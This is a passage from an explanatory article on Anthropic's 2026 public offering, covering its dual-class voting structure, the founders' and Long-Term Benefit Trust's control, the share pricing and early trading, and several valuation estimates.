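Public shareholders have very little voting power. Each Class A share carries one vote, but a company owned by the seven co-founders holds a single Class F share with 50.1% of the votes on most questions, enough to outvote everyone else combined. The Long-Term Benefit Trust separately elects a majority of the board. Business partners mostly hold Class N shares, which normally carry no votes, so Google can't use such shares to influence Anthropic, its competitor.

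The founders' special share pays nothing. Each founder has pledged to give away 80% of their ordinary stake and can do so without losing any control, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (2026). Their control ends only if fewer than three of them remain in the holding company for 90 days. The trust's power has no end date, but an amendment can change it.

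These rules make it much easier for Anthropic to refuse profitable work. Public shareholders angry about a lost Pentagon contract, or about the decision to stay out of China, cannot try to replace the directors as they could at an ordinary company.

The same rules would protect the founders if they became less cautious. Shareholders would have as little power to make Anthropic turn down more work as to make it turn down less. The trust is meant to be a check, but Mowshowitz concluded that the founders and employees together could overrule it. He also thought it still looked like a body for good corporate governance rather than for AI safety. In practice, people inside Anthropic will decide what it refuses to do, as they did when they dropped the promise to pause.

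### The sale

On 10 November Anthropic planned to offer 825 million shares at $70 to $78 each. On 18 November it set the price at $83, which Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026) attributes to strong demand. The offering grew to 980 million shares, worth about $81 billion. It was the largest on record, and Dina's *Anthropic IPO prices at $83 a share, above range, at about $1.5tn* (2026) notes that it was larger than SpaceX's sale in June.

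Trading began on 19 November, and the shares closed that day 17% higher, at about $97, according to the Associated Press's *Anthropic pulled off the biggest IPO ever* (2026). Within a week they had fallen below $83, according to Thomas Terrats in Fortune's *Is Anthropic's IPO a boom or a bust?* (2026). By 4 December they were at around $120, about 45% above the offer price, according to Fortune's *OpenAI's revenue growth rate is reportedly stagnating* (2026).

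Anthropic's value at the offer price depends on which shares are counted. The first two rows below use the numbers that Bot Mutiny took from the 10 November amendment. The last row works backwards from the $1.5 trillion figure in press reports, including Associated Press' *Anthropic reportedly prices its IPO at $83 per share* (2026).

| Shares counted | Number | Value at $83 | Compared with $965 billion in May |
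|---|---|---|---|
| Shares in existence after the sale | 13.09 billion | $1.09 trillion | 13% higher |
| Those, plus options and stock awards not yet turned into shares | 15.93 billion | $1.32 trillion | 37% higher |
| The number implied by press reports | About 18.1 billion | $1.5 trillion | 55% higher |

The filing's numbers predate the increase to 980 million shares, which would add at most $13 billion to the value. Valuations in private funding rounds usually include options and stock awards, so the second row is probably the fairest comparison with May. Some of that 37% is the cash that buyers paid for new shares. The press figure implies about two billion more shares than the second row, perhaps because it includes other securities that can convert into shares.

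By any of these counts, Anthropic was worth more in November than in May, despite the export order, the open letter and the Journal's reporting. Buyers could read 94 pages about what might go wrong, and they still paid more than Anthropic had first asked. Many must have expected large profits, or at least to resell the shares for more. They evidently did not think that the government's hostility or the partners' complaints would ruin the business.

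People buy shares in companies they don't trust. Amodei had compared his rivals to tobacco companies, whose shares investors readily buy. An investor might even welcome customers' complaints about Anthropic's prices, as long as those customers keep paying.

The share price also moved too fast to be a measure of trust. It rose more than 45% in under two weeks, and partners, rivals and officials probably didn't change their minds about Anthropic that quickly. The offering covered only about 7% of the company, and anyone who thought Anthropic reckless or dishonest could choose not to buy shares.

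The share price affects how easily Anthropic can meet its commitments. To raise another $100 billion, it would have to issue about 1.2 billion new shares at $83, but only about 830 million at $120.
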